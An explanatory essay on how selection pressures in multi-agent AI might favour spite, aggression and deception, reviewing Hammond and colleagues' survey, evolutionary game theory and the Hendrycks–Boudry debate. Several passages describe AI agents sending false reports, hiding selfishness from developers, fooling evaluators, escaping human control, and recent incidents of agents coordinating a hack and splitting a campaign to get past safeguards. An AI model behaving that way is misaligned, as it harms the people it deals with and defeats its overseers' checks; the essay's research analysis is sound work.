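# Selection pressures as a risk factor in multi-agent AI systems

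## What the report claims

The report claims that selection pressures in multi-agent AI systems could favour agents with traits such as aggression, spite or deceptiveness, especially where agents compete. A multi-agent system is one in which several AI agents act, affect one another and may adapt to one another. A selection pressure is anything that makes some traits of those agents persist or spread and others disappear, such as a training objective, a developer's decision to retire a model, or customers' preference for one product over its rival.

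*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) makes the claim in a wider survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, published the survey in February 2025. It has 44 authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including Google DeepMind. According to a note on the first page, the author list is so long that authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim, so the number of authors does not show how widely the argument about selection is supported. The Anh Han of Teesside University co-led the section on selection.

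The survey distinguishes three ways in which a multi-agent system can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome where at least one of them could have done better without any other doing worse. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, such as when they are sellers in a market. Hammond and colleagues name seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to these failures: selection pressures, information that some agents have and others lack, network effects, unstable dynamics among agents that adapt to one another, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or capabilities that exist only at the level of the group), and multi-agent security. They acknowledge that the factors may overlap and that there may be others.

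Most of this was a forecast. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *New Report*, said that most of the dynamics had "not yet emerged". By August 2026, Will Anderson, the foundation's research strategist, could cite three prominent cases in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. OpenAI agents had secretly coordinated to hack another company, Anthropic agents had coordinated while pressing an open-source maintainer to accept malware, and a hacking group had split a campaign among sub-agents to get past safeguards. These cases concern coordination and security, and are not evidence that training or the market favours bad traits over time.

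### What counts as selection

Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures as forces that shape how a biological or artificial system evolves by influencing how it adapts to the demands of its environment. They describe these forces at two main levels.

The first level is training by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's numerical parameters step by step to reduce its error on a training objective. Hammond and colleagues call it the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems and compare it to the development of a single organism. At the second level, developers, consumers and regulators decide which models to use, copy or ban. Hammond and colleagues compare these choices to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. Selection can also act on culture, as when a negotiating strategy or a successful prompt passes from agent to agent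 without any change to the underlying models.

There is some looseness in this. In biology an organism's development is not itself selection among organisms, yet the definition counts gradient descent as a selection pressure. It helps to have a stricter standard at hand, and the usual one comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry gives Lewontin's three conditions, in the version of 1970, roughly as follows:

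- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Differential fitness: individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in what affects their success.

The three conditions can be met without genes, and regardless of who or what does the selecting. A market in AI models seems to meet them reasonably well, because models differ, firms and customers keep some and drop others, and a new model often inherits code, training data or parameters from an older one. Gradient descent on a single model fits less well, because it revises one set of parameters rather than acting on a population whose members leave different numbers of copies. Training methods that maintain a population of agents and copy the best performers fit much better. Hammond and colleagues mention such methods, along with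 the replacement of models after deployment, as pressures that "could become more relevant in future".

Meeting the three conditions does not guarantee that a given trait will spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records several counterexamples, including populations that meet all three but settle into a stable mixture of types. It also reports a stricter requirement from the philosopher Samir Okasha. He holds that a population evolves in response to selection only if Cov(*w*, *z′*) > 0, where *w* is the number of offspring a parent leaves and *z′* is the average value of a trait among those offspring. This means that parents with more offspring must tend to have offspring that show more of the trait. Suppose a bargaining agent wins customers by bluffing. Its commercial success spreads bluffing only if the models that developers build from it also bluff, which they won't if developers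 keep the architecture but retrain it on data that removes the habit.

Hammond and colleagues expect that where selection does operate on AI, it could work faster than it does on organisms. The pace of natural selection and the size of genetic differences limit biological change, though for modern humans the spread of culture is the more important limit. AI agents face no such limits. Gradient descent updates their parameters efficiently, engineers can rewrite and recombine their software almost at will, and the agents can quickly pass large amounts of information to one another. Their behaviour can change even faster without retraining, through in-context learning (a model's adjustment to the material in its prompt) or automated search for better prompts. Other adaptive agents around them could add to the selection pressure. They note in a footnote that this speed may also let researchers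 test models of selection more quickly and easily on AI than on animals.

### Two distinctions

Selection pressure differs from competitive pressure, which is rivalry between agents at a given moment. Hammond and colleagues point out that competitive pressure can exist even where adaptation is impossible. For example, two trading programs with fixed rules may compete by bidding against each other all day, but there is no selection as long as nobody updates, copies or replaces either of them.

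The other distinction is between dispositions and capabilities. A capability is something an agent can do. A disposition is a lasting tendency in how an agent pursues its goals, so it can be largely independent of what those goals are. For example, two purchasing agents with identical instructions might differ in how readily they lie to a seller. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that talking about dispositions risks anthropomorphism, but think it becomes more meaningful as agents interact in more open-ended and human-like ways. The vaguer and more general an agent's assignment is, the more its dispositions can affect what it does.

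The two are not fully separate, since an agent might become more deceptive only after it can deceive reliably. Combative dispositions are also not always bad. In a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation lists vengefulness and spite among the tendencies it wants researchers to study, and observes that punitiveness can help or harm cooperation depending on context. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that cooperation often depends on someone's willingness to punish cheats, though they consider vengefulness a crude way to do so.

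### How undesirable traits could arise

**Competition.** Hammond and colleagues find it plausible that evolution selected for conflict-prone dispositions in humans, including vengefulness, aggression, selfishness, dishonesty and spite towards out-groups. They suggest that similar traits could arise in machine-learning systems trained in more competitive multi-agent settings. This might happen if developers select systems on relative performance, so that one agent's loss is another's gain, or if they give agents directly opposed objectives, such as control of the same limited resource.

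Hammond and colleagues qualify their claim with modal verbs and give no probability. They do not say that competition always breeds aggression or that bad traits are inevitable. Elsewhere in the same section, they expect the mechanism to work in the other direction too, so an agent trained where cooperation is rewarded is more likely to learn cooperative dispositions. Their claim is much weaker than Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument, which they cite, that natural selection favours AI systems over humans. They also include a case study in which populations of different language models sustained very different levels of cooperation.

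**Human data.** Models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then often tune them on people's judgements of their answers. Both steps can pass on human biases. Hammond and colleagues single out some that are known to impede negotiation, including the "fixed-pie error" (the mistaken belief that whatever one side gains the other must lose) and the tendency to judge as fair whatever suits oneself. Models might also pick up vengefulness, which may make conflicts worse. Other human habits of thought could reduce the risk of conflict, so the net effect is unclear.

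On this route, unlike the first, a model can absorb the fixed-pie error while training alone. Other agents matter only later, when the model bargains with one. The selection pressure here is the ordinary training objective, which rewards imitating human text or gaining the approval of human raters, and the evolutionary comparison adds little to the explanation.

**Co-adaptation.** The last route concerns capabilities. When agents learn against each other, each exploits the others' weaknesses, which forces them to improve. Researchers call this an autocurriculum because the agents in effect set one another's training tasks. Developers have used this process deliberately. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, owed much of its strength to games against itself. The worry is that the same process could continue among agents in the outside world and might produce capabilities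 for ends that people do not understand.

Hammond and colleagues cite two experiments. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, the seekers received the opposite, and neither team was rewarded for touching objects. Six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy followed, beginning with simple running and chasing. At about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away beforehand. At about 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the experimenters had not expected the simulation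 to allow. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes as well.

This is good evidence that competition can produce skills that no one specified. It is weaker evidence that such growth may be open-ended and therefore fundamentally unpredictable, a suggestion that Hammond and colleagues hedge with a "could". Baker and colleagues describe the space of strategies in their environment as inherently bounded and unlikely to extend beyond the six stages. The experiment also provides little evidence about dispositions, since hiding and seeking were the agents' assigned tasks from the start.

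The other experiment is about deceptive messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first trained teams of simulated robots to share information while exploring a grid or finding their way through it. They then replaced one member with an agent that sought only its own reward, and froze the behaviour of the rest. The new agent learned to send false reports about what it had seen, which steered the others to its advantage, although its training did not reward deception as such. Across three tasks it scored between 112% and 229% higher than a self-interested agent that could not communicate. In the basic exploration task it averaged about 104 points with messages and 46 without, while its teammates' average fell from 67 to 46.

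When the agents were not competing for the same resources, the ability to send manipulative messages made no difference. The self-interested agent's advantage also disappeared when Blumenkamp and Prorok let its teammates resume learning. In the exploration task, its score dropped to about 33 points and the team's recovered to 61. Hammond and colleagues present the experiment as an example of what co-adaptation can produce, but manipulation helped only while the other agents could not adapt. The result may therefore be better evidence of a risk to deployed agents whose behaviour is fixed than of an arms race between agents that keep learning.

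### The research agenda

Hammond and colleagues say that researchers have given relatively little thought to pressures specific to multi-agent interaction, and they propose five lines of work. One is to evaluate agents against diverse co-players, including hostile ones. Developers often test whether what the report calls "solipsistic" agents can cope with new environments, but much less often whether they can cope with new co-players. Joel Leibo, one of the report's 44 authors, has since developed the point with other colleagues in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026). That paper argues that training which treats the world as a fixed source of feedback prepares a system badly for deployment, because deployment changes the world.

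Hammond and colleagues also propose designing training environments as a curriculum, in which easy cooperative problems prepare agents for harder ones. Test environments could contain "honeypots", situations that tempt an agent to betray another when nobody appears to be watching. Another proposal is to investigate which concepts from evolutionary game theory apply to artificial agents. This field studies both how a behaviour's success depends on how common it already is and how strongly a population favours its more successful members. Researchers could then simulate populations to study the effects of different selection pressures, provided that they can make the simulations realistic enough to be informative and simple enough to analyse.

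The remaining proposal, which the authors consider perhaps the most important, is to study how training data and training schemes affect dispositions. This requires ways of measuring dispositions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* sketches a programme for doing so, which is to work out which properties of agents cause which outcomes when agents interact, then evaluate how far actual agents have those properties.

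Under this heading, Hammond and colleagues also ask whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, a question that bears directly on their first route to bad traits. They also ask whether any such effect survives later fine-tuning or carries over to tasks unlike those in training, and they describe these questions as largely unanswered. The answers would matter for policy, because in their discussion of governance they suggest that if training in multi-agent settings does exacerbate certain risks, development standards could caution against it, especially where the setting may reward strategic behaviour and deception.

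The question also matters to researchers who use tournaments to find good strategies for games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. A prize for finishing first rewards relative performance, so entrants can gain by lowering their rivals' scores. In July 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* examined how to reward entrants without creating this incentive.

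## Why competition could favour spite and aggression

Hammond and colleagues' first route to bad traits begins with selection on relative performance. Suppose that *N* agents have 10 points each, and that one of them can pay 1 point to make a single rival lose 3. The attacker ends with 9 points. Its rivals' average falls by 3/(*N* − 1), because the average spreads one rival's loss over all of them. The attacker's lead over that average therefore changes by

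−1 + 3/(*N* − 1).

Selecting agents on relative scores can favour spite in a small pool but not in a large one. With two agents, the attacker gains a lead of 2 points. With four it breaks even, and with ten it falls about 0.67 points behind. The attacker's own score drops by 1 in every case, so selecting agents on absolute scores would never favour the attack.

Whether selection favours aggression also depends on the selection rule and the type of attack. Suppose three agents have 10 points each, and one gives up 1 point to make a single rival lose 3. The attacker is then half a point above its rivals' average, but the bystander still has 10 points, so a developer who keeps only the top scorer would keep the bystander. If the attack instead made every rival lose 3 points, the attacker would lead each of them by 2, however many there were.

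Game theorists have a more general version of this result. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can displace once a whole population follows it. The standard definition assumes an infinite population. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended it to finite populations and found that stable players act both to raise their own payoffs and to lower their competitors'. The smaller the population, the more they act to lower competitors' payoffs. According to *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests* (Leininger, 2008), when *N* agents meet in random pairs, stable behaviour maximises an agent's own payoff minus 1/(*N* − 1) times its opponent's. This is the same weight as in the example above, and it shrinks towards zero as *N* grows.

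The effect can be large. In one kind of contest that Leininger analyses, two rivals spend money on a chance to win a prize, and each one's chance equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is 100, rivals who care only about their own profit spend 25 each and expect to gain 25 each. In a population of two, the evolutionarily stable amount is 50 each, which uses up the whole prize. In a population of ten, it is about 28 each. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) shows that stable spending can exceed the value of the prize in some contests of this type.

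### Four routes to a spiteful motive

Schaffer uses "spiteful" to describe what an agent does, while *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses it to describe a motive. In the paper's sense, an agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This includes vengefulness and hostility to particular groups, but not punishment used purely as a deterrent.

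Selection for motives such as spite matters because agents generally work to preserve their preferences, which may therefore outlast other features of their behaviour. Spite also weakens the incentive to avoid conflict. Suppose two agents can split 10 points evenly or fight and end up with 3 each. Fighting leaves a selfish agent 2 points worse off, but an agent that counts half of its rival's loss as a gain is only 1 point worse off.

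Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which machine learning might select for spite. The most direct is that spite serves as a proxy for reward. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, wanting to harm rivals leads to behaviour that often scores well. This requires only that harming rivals reliably improves the agent's standing in training. The rivals need not notice the motive or react to it.

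Even without competition, a model trained to copy people may develop a preference for retaliation if the demonstrations include enough cases of people retaliating at their own expense.

Spite could also result from a failure of generalisation, in which an agent learns a useful tendency in training and then applies it too widely. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that learn to cooperate under the threat of permanent retaliation. If the threat works, no agent carries it out in training, so training never penalises its harshness. The agents may then retaliate far too severely when they meet a defector after deployment. People may have a similar flaw, since in laboratory games they take revenge even on partners they know they will not meet again, when deterrence would be pointless.

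### Spite as a commitment

Finally, competition could favour spite because it can serve as a commitment device. If others believe that an agent will accept large losses in a conflict, they may give way to it. This works only if they can perceive the agent's disposition and backing down is their best response. The second condition tends to hold in games with strategic substitutes, where more effort by one player reduces what the other gains from extra effort. In Chicken, for example, the more likely one driver is to hold course, the less the other gains by doing the same.

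*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, 2022) studies a family of games that includes the following market. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. A selfish seller maximises its own profit, while a spiteful one maximises its own profit minus a third of its rival's. Each seller knows the other's type.

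| Sellers | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Spiteful and selfish | 4.8 and 3.6 | 3.6 | 17.28 and 12.96 |
| Spiteful and spiteful | 4.5 and 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 and 13.5 |

In a population of selfish sellers, a rare spiteful one earns 17.28 instead of 16, because its rival expects it to produce a lot and cuts back. Once spite is common, selfish sellers earn 12.96 and spiteful ones earn 13.5, so selfishness cannot return. Every seller then earns less than before, although buyers benefit from the lower price. In a result that DiGiovanni and colleagues restate, the economist Alex Possajennikov showed in 2000 that the only stable weight on the other player's payoff is κ/(2 − κ), where κ measures how one player's action affects the other's payoff. In this market κ is −1, so the weight is −1/3. When κ is positive, meaning that players benefit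 from each other's efforts, the weight is positive too, so selection favours altruism.

If the selfish seller cannot see that its rival is spiteful, it keeps producing 4. The spiteful seller then earns about 15.6, less than the 16 it would earn by being selfish. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* shows more generally that, in a similar class of games, only selfish preferences are stable when information is incomplete. Yet the hidden spiteful seller earns more than its rival, which gets about 13.3. Hidden spite therefore loses when selection depends on absolute profits across a large population, but it can win when selection depends on which of two rivals earns more.

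DiGiovanni and colleagues weaken the case for spite and then partly rebuild it. Earlier models assumed that agents always respond rationally to each other's known preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues add agents that always take the same action, such as a seller that always produces 4 and so cannot be pressured into producing less. They prove that, in a class of symmetric two-player games, spite or altruism is then no longer the only stable outcome. They also prove that if working out a best response lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is the fixed action that selfish players would choose.

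In simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues, populations of ten agents played two different games and incurred a penalty for each separate rule they used. When the penalty was large enough, agents did better with one general preference than with a rule for each game, and the population converged on that preference. When one game involved strong harm between players and the other weak benefits, spite evolved even if the harmful game made up only about a tenth of play. When harms and benefits were equally strong and equally frequent, altruism evolved. These results are not proofs, and they depend on a penalty 100 to 200 times as large as the one for rational calculation, which DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge may look unrealistic. They also assume throughout that agents know one another's preferences. With those caveats, they suggest that AI agents trained together might develop such preferences,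 because training often favours simple policies.

### Why aggression can persist without becoming universal

Competition can also sustain aggression in agents that have no wish to harm anyone. In the hawk–dove game, a standard model in evolutionary game theory, agents meet in pairs over a prize worth 4. Two doves share it and get 2 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the whole prize and the dove gets nothing. Two hawks fight until one wins the prize and the other loses 10 through injury, so each averages −3.

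If a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 4 − 7*p* and a dove 2 − 2*p*. When 10% are hawks, hawks average 3.3 and doves 1.8, so hawks spread. When 70% are hawks, hawks average −0.9 and doves 0.6, so hawks decline. Both types average 1.2 when 40% are hawks. A population of only doves would average 2, but the first hawk in it would get 4.

This is frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a trait depends on how common it is. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) concluded from a theoretical study of animal contests that evenly matched ones are likely to lead to a stable mixture of this kind. The mixture can consist of different types of individual or of individuals that vary their behaviour. Among AI agents, 40% aggression could mean that 40% of products always fight, or that every copy of one product fights 40% of the time, a pattern that a short test could easily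 miss.

Aggression fails to take over only because an injury outweighs the prize. If an injury reduced a hawk's payoff by only 3, hawks would average 0.5 against each other. They would then do better than doves however common they were, and doves would disappear. Some software agents may be closer to this case, for example if their developers can cheaply restore them after a failed attack.

### Self-copying machines

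Hammond and colleagues also cite *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), which presents an economic model without spite or fighting. Its machines use electricity to produce consumer goods and more machines, and each machine installs its own software on every machine it makes. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and devotes the rest of its output to consumers. Firms buy machines in a competitive market and decide how much electricity to give them, so people can always switch a machine off, but they cannot modify its software.

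Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient economy can be stable if buyers can see exactly how each machine is programmed. The market can put a price of zero on machines that copy themselves too much, and firms then give them less electricity. If buyers cannot see the programming at all, the only stable outcome is that machines produce only machines and human consumption falls to zero. Ely and Szentes's main theorem is that the same happens if buyers see an imperfect signal of how many copies a machine made, however accurate that signal is.

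The proof compares how much a small deviation gains with how likely it is to be noticed. Suppose errors in the signal never exceed 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards that limit. A machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself gives a suspicious signal only about 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers destroyed all its copies whenever that happened, its line would still grow by about 0.5% per generation.

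This result depends on large errors being vanishingly rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine would give a suspicious signal 5% of the time, and the same calculation would no longer show that its line grows. The theorem also relies on software that copies itself unchanged and that nobody can correct. It therefore supports the specific claim about spite less well than the general idea that a market can select for traits its customers do not want. Ely and Szentes distinguish their model from Hendrycks's argument because their machines do not compete directly with people.

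### Punishment, reciprocity and motive

One objection to the case so far is that cooperation often depends on punishing cheats, as Hammond and colleagues themselves point out. Suppose that two agents earn 3 points each for every round in which they cooperate, that exploiting a cooperator earns 5, and that mutual hostility earns 1 each. Over ten rounds, an agent that cooperates with its partner earns 30 points. An agent that exploits its partner earns 5 in the first round, but if the partner is hostile from then on, it earns only 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. If the partner kept cooperating instead, the exploiter would earn 50. Macé and colleagues accept that punishment can be necessary and want AI agents to punish uncooperative behaviour in some cases, but they say researchers still need tests that distinguish justified punishment from spite.

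Selection can also favour kinder traits. *On the evolutionary stability of preferences for reciprocity* (2000) shows that a preference for reciprocity can survive under various conditions in a modelled population of reciprocators and opportunists. *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013) finds that even under conditions that discourage cooperation, selection can produce either selfish agents or agents that care about others, depending on migration between generations. *Why do you hate me?* (Dufwenberg and Güth, 2000) finds that spite may survive in small populations or in markets with strategic substitutes, but that evolution eliminates it where selfishness promotes efficiency. Which traits spread under competition therefore also depends on the size of the population, what agents know about one another and whether they gain from each other's success.

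The argument's step from behaviour to motive is harder to justify. An agent that harms rivals because doing so raises its training score may stop as soon as the scoring changes. Macé and colleagues do not claim to know how training shapes an AI system's final goals. If early habits become lasting goals, developers would have to predict which habits a training scheme produces and what goals those habits turn into. If the path of training matters little, the outcome depends on the training objective and on which solutions neural networks tend to learn. In that case, training that rewards beating others could still lead to spite if the system comes to value what the objective rewards.

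### Remedies and their risks

The simplest proposal from Macé and colleagues is to select agents on absolute performance. In the opening example, this removes the benefit of attacking, since attacking always lowers the attacker's own score. But it does not address spite as a commitment, because the spiteful seller in the market example did well in absolute terms, as do hawks when they are rare. For such cases, Macé and colleagues propose removing games with strategic substitutes from training.

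They also suggest replacing zero-sum tasks, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, with other tasks that teach the same skills. They make an exception where this would interfere with debate, a safety technique in which AI systems argue against each other. Other proposals are to filter spiteful examples out of human data, and to search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there. Any of these could make an agent less capable, so Macé and colleagues want evidence that the loss of capability would be small. Hammond and colleagues leave open how much difference absolute scoring would make in practice.

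Another option is to reward agents for benefiting others, which should offset any incentive to harm that training creates. Making cooperation more valuable may not work as well on its own. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (Heydon, 2023) examines an earlier finding that in finite populations, larger benefits from helpful behaviour can lead selection to favour spite. Relative scoring may be one reason. If an agent gives up 1 point so that its only rival gains 3, it falls 4 points behind, and a larger benefit to the rival would put it further behind.

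The main danger of reducing spite is that a less spiteful agent may be easier to exploit. Misaligned rivals could offer worse deals to an agent that shares human values if they believe it will not fight back. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know how spiteful an agent is or may already have committed to a strategy. They also expect their remedies to matter mostly when alignment has failed, in which case the agent made easier to exploit would not share human values. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm. If rivals cannot tell how spiteful an agent is, its spite cannot intimidate them either, which also limits Macé and colleagues' concern about commitment.

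## Is AI development natural selection or domestication?

In the models of spite and aggression above, whatever scores well leaves more copies, and nobody intervenes to prevent it. AI developers, however, can decide which systems to build on and which to retire, just as a breeder can refuse to breed from an aggressive dog even if it wins every fight. People who expect evolution to make AI selfish disagree with their critics mainly about how much protection this offers.

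### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects domestication to offer little protection in the long run, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here means spreading one's own information, often at others' expense, and it requires no intention. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense.

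For the first premise, Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, and that competition between firms and between states will decide which systems spread. Hendrycks imagines that companies check their agents' work carefully at first, then stop after months without a mistake because checking costs money, and that companies that keep checking fall behind.

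The same pressure applies to the rules that companies give their agents. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous one tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can take every action the first can, plus some unlawful ones, so the best result available to it is at least as good. It may rarely use the extra options, but it does better whenever they help.

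This reasoning assumes that other people treat both agents the same way. If customers and trading partners can tell the two apart, the law-abiding agent may get deals that the other is not offered. The spiteful seller in the earlier market example likewise gained only because its rival could see its type. Hendrycks's example is therefore strongest where outsiders cannot check which rules an agent follows.

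To support the second premise, Hendrycks has to explain why the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature would not protect people. One is kin selection, which favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* the benefit to the relative and *c* the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so kin selection favours giving up 1 unit if the sibling gains more than 2. Between a person and an AI system *r* is practically zero, so no realistic benefit is large enough. (Hendrycks's statement of the rule reverses the inequality, but the conclusion follows from the standard version.) But AI systems could be closely related to one another, so kin selection might lead them to favour their own kind over people.

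Reciprocity fails for a different reason. It lasts only while each side has something to offer, and Hendrycks doubts that people would have much to offer AI systems far more capable than themselves. People rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. Groups of only AI systems would likewise outperform mixed groups once the humans no longer added anything.

Hendrycks describes AI development as natural selection even though firms choose their AI systems on purpose. He argues in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. His more substantial argument, in the main text, is that competition limits what any one chooser can achieve. Microsoft required people to use Internet Explorer for certain websites and prevented them from removing it, but they left for better browsers anyway. Its replacement, Edge,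 uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. Similarly, a firm may deliberately choose a scrupulous agent and then lose its market to a firm that did not.

Hammond and colleagues' weaker claim could be true even if selection never overpowers human choices and AI systems never stop needing people.

### The case for domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The minimal conditions cover any selection process, including a breeder's choices, but the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the outcome.

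The argument's main example is dogs. People have often killed dogs that attacked them, or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Dog breeding meets all the minimal conditions for selection, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness because breeders wanted that.

To make the comparison more precise, Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces". Godfrey-Smith places populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into those that evolve by natural selection and those that do not. The dimensions include how faithfully parents are copied, whether small changes in design make small differences to success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Most animal populations are close to the standard case of natural selection. Empires are a marginal case, since some grow at the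 expense of others but they do not clearly reproduce.

Boudry and Friederich think AI development is also likely to be a marginal case of natural selection. Animals inherit their features from their parents, but AI developers borrow features from competitors and freely published models, so lines of descent become tangled. Developers can also replace large parts of a design at once, whereas evolution mostly proceeds by small modifications. Most importantly, people have some understanding of what they are building and choose which changes to try and which results to keep.

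Borrowing across lineages may not offer much protection. If one firm finds that a deceptive sales technique works, its competitors can copy the technique without waiting for that firm to take over the market. Large design changes could matter more. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average value into two parts:

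change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average of (*z′* − *z*) after selection.

Here *z* is the trait, *f* is an individual's reproductive success, *f̄* is the population's average success, and *z′* is the expected trait of the individual's offspring. The first part measures selection, and the second measures how offspring differ from their parents. Suppose half of all agents are deceptive, and each deceptive agent leaves 20% more successors than an honest one. Selection alone would raise the deceptive share from 50% to about 54.5%. If developers redesigned a fifth of the deceptive agents' successors to be honest, the share would instead fall to about 43.6%.

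Redesign can therefore outweigh selection, provided that it tends to remove the trait. In Harris's own model, AI systems design their successors, which may differ radically from them, while people decide how much computing power each line receives. Without further assumptions, success need not increase over the generations and can even fall to zero. But a little faithful copying can make selection effective again. If success has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of "locked" copies of itself, the population concentrates at the highest level of success it can reach.

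Boudry and Friederich also concede that "domesticated" does not mean safe. The word means that people control reproduction, and people sometimes select for aggression, as breeders of fighting dogs do. An army that selected its AI systems for lethality would be domesticating them too. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied themselves and competed for resources without human control would be dangerous. They call this "going feral", the term for domestic animals that escape and breed on their own.

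### What markets select for

Market competition is a harder case, because it can produce results that no participant intended. Boudry and Friederich answer with the examples of aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a failure can ruin them. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed poor security and led to costly settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although some critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

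These examples support Boudry and Friederich's claim that competition need not erode safety if buyers want safety and regulation and liability law require it. Air travel meets this condition unusually well, since crashes are public and passengers are among the victims. The condition is less likely to hold when a company's purchasing agent lies to suppliers, because the lies harm the suppliers rather than the company, and the suppliers may never find out.

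Boudry and Friederich consider two further differences between AI and these technologies. The first is that AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few known ways for it to fail. Boudry and Friederich reply that more uses also mean more kinds of testing, and hence more human selection. The second is that AI systems are opaque, even to their developers. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics, and that their selection was not blind as a result. They acknowledge that this ignorance did make breeding risky, and that potato varieties often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

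### Can selectors see the trait?

People can select against a trait only if they can detect it. An AI system that understood how people choose between systems might hide its selfishness and pass as docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it is meant to explain. They add that natural selection could produce this selfishness only if each generation became slightly more selfish without developers ever noticing and responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

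This is a good reply to the claim that scheming explains how selfishness begins, but it does not cover traits that escape notice without anyone hiding them. In *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if an agent betrays its partner once in 10,000 deals, a test of 1,000 deals has about a 90% chance of finding nothing.

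Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this carries some risk but answers that breeders, too, always selected on outward traits. The poisonous potatoes suggest that this is only partly reassuring. Müller and colleagues, whose work is summarised in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, also argue that breeding livestock did not make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that chess programs became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that greater ability in one task need not bring a desire to escape, but it is weaker evidence about agents whose work includes persuading people.

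A trait can also spread because it improves a system's evaluation results without making the system more capable. Harris considers a case in which a system's reproductive success is the sum of its genuine capability and its success at fooling human evaluators. Selection then favours both, even though people decide which systems receive resources. Suppose two designs each earn 5 points for capability, but one earns 2 more by misleading its evaluators. If both copy themselves faithfully and receive resources in proportion to their points, the ratio of deceptive to honest systems is multiplied by 7/5 in each generation. Starting from one system in a thousand, the deceptive design would make up about 46% of the population after 20 generations.

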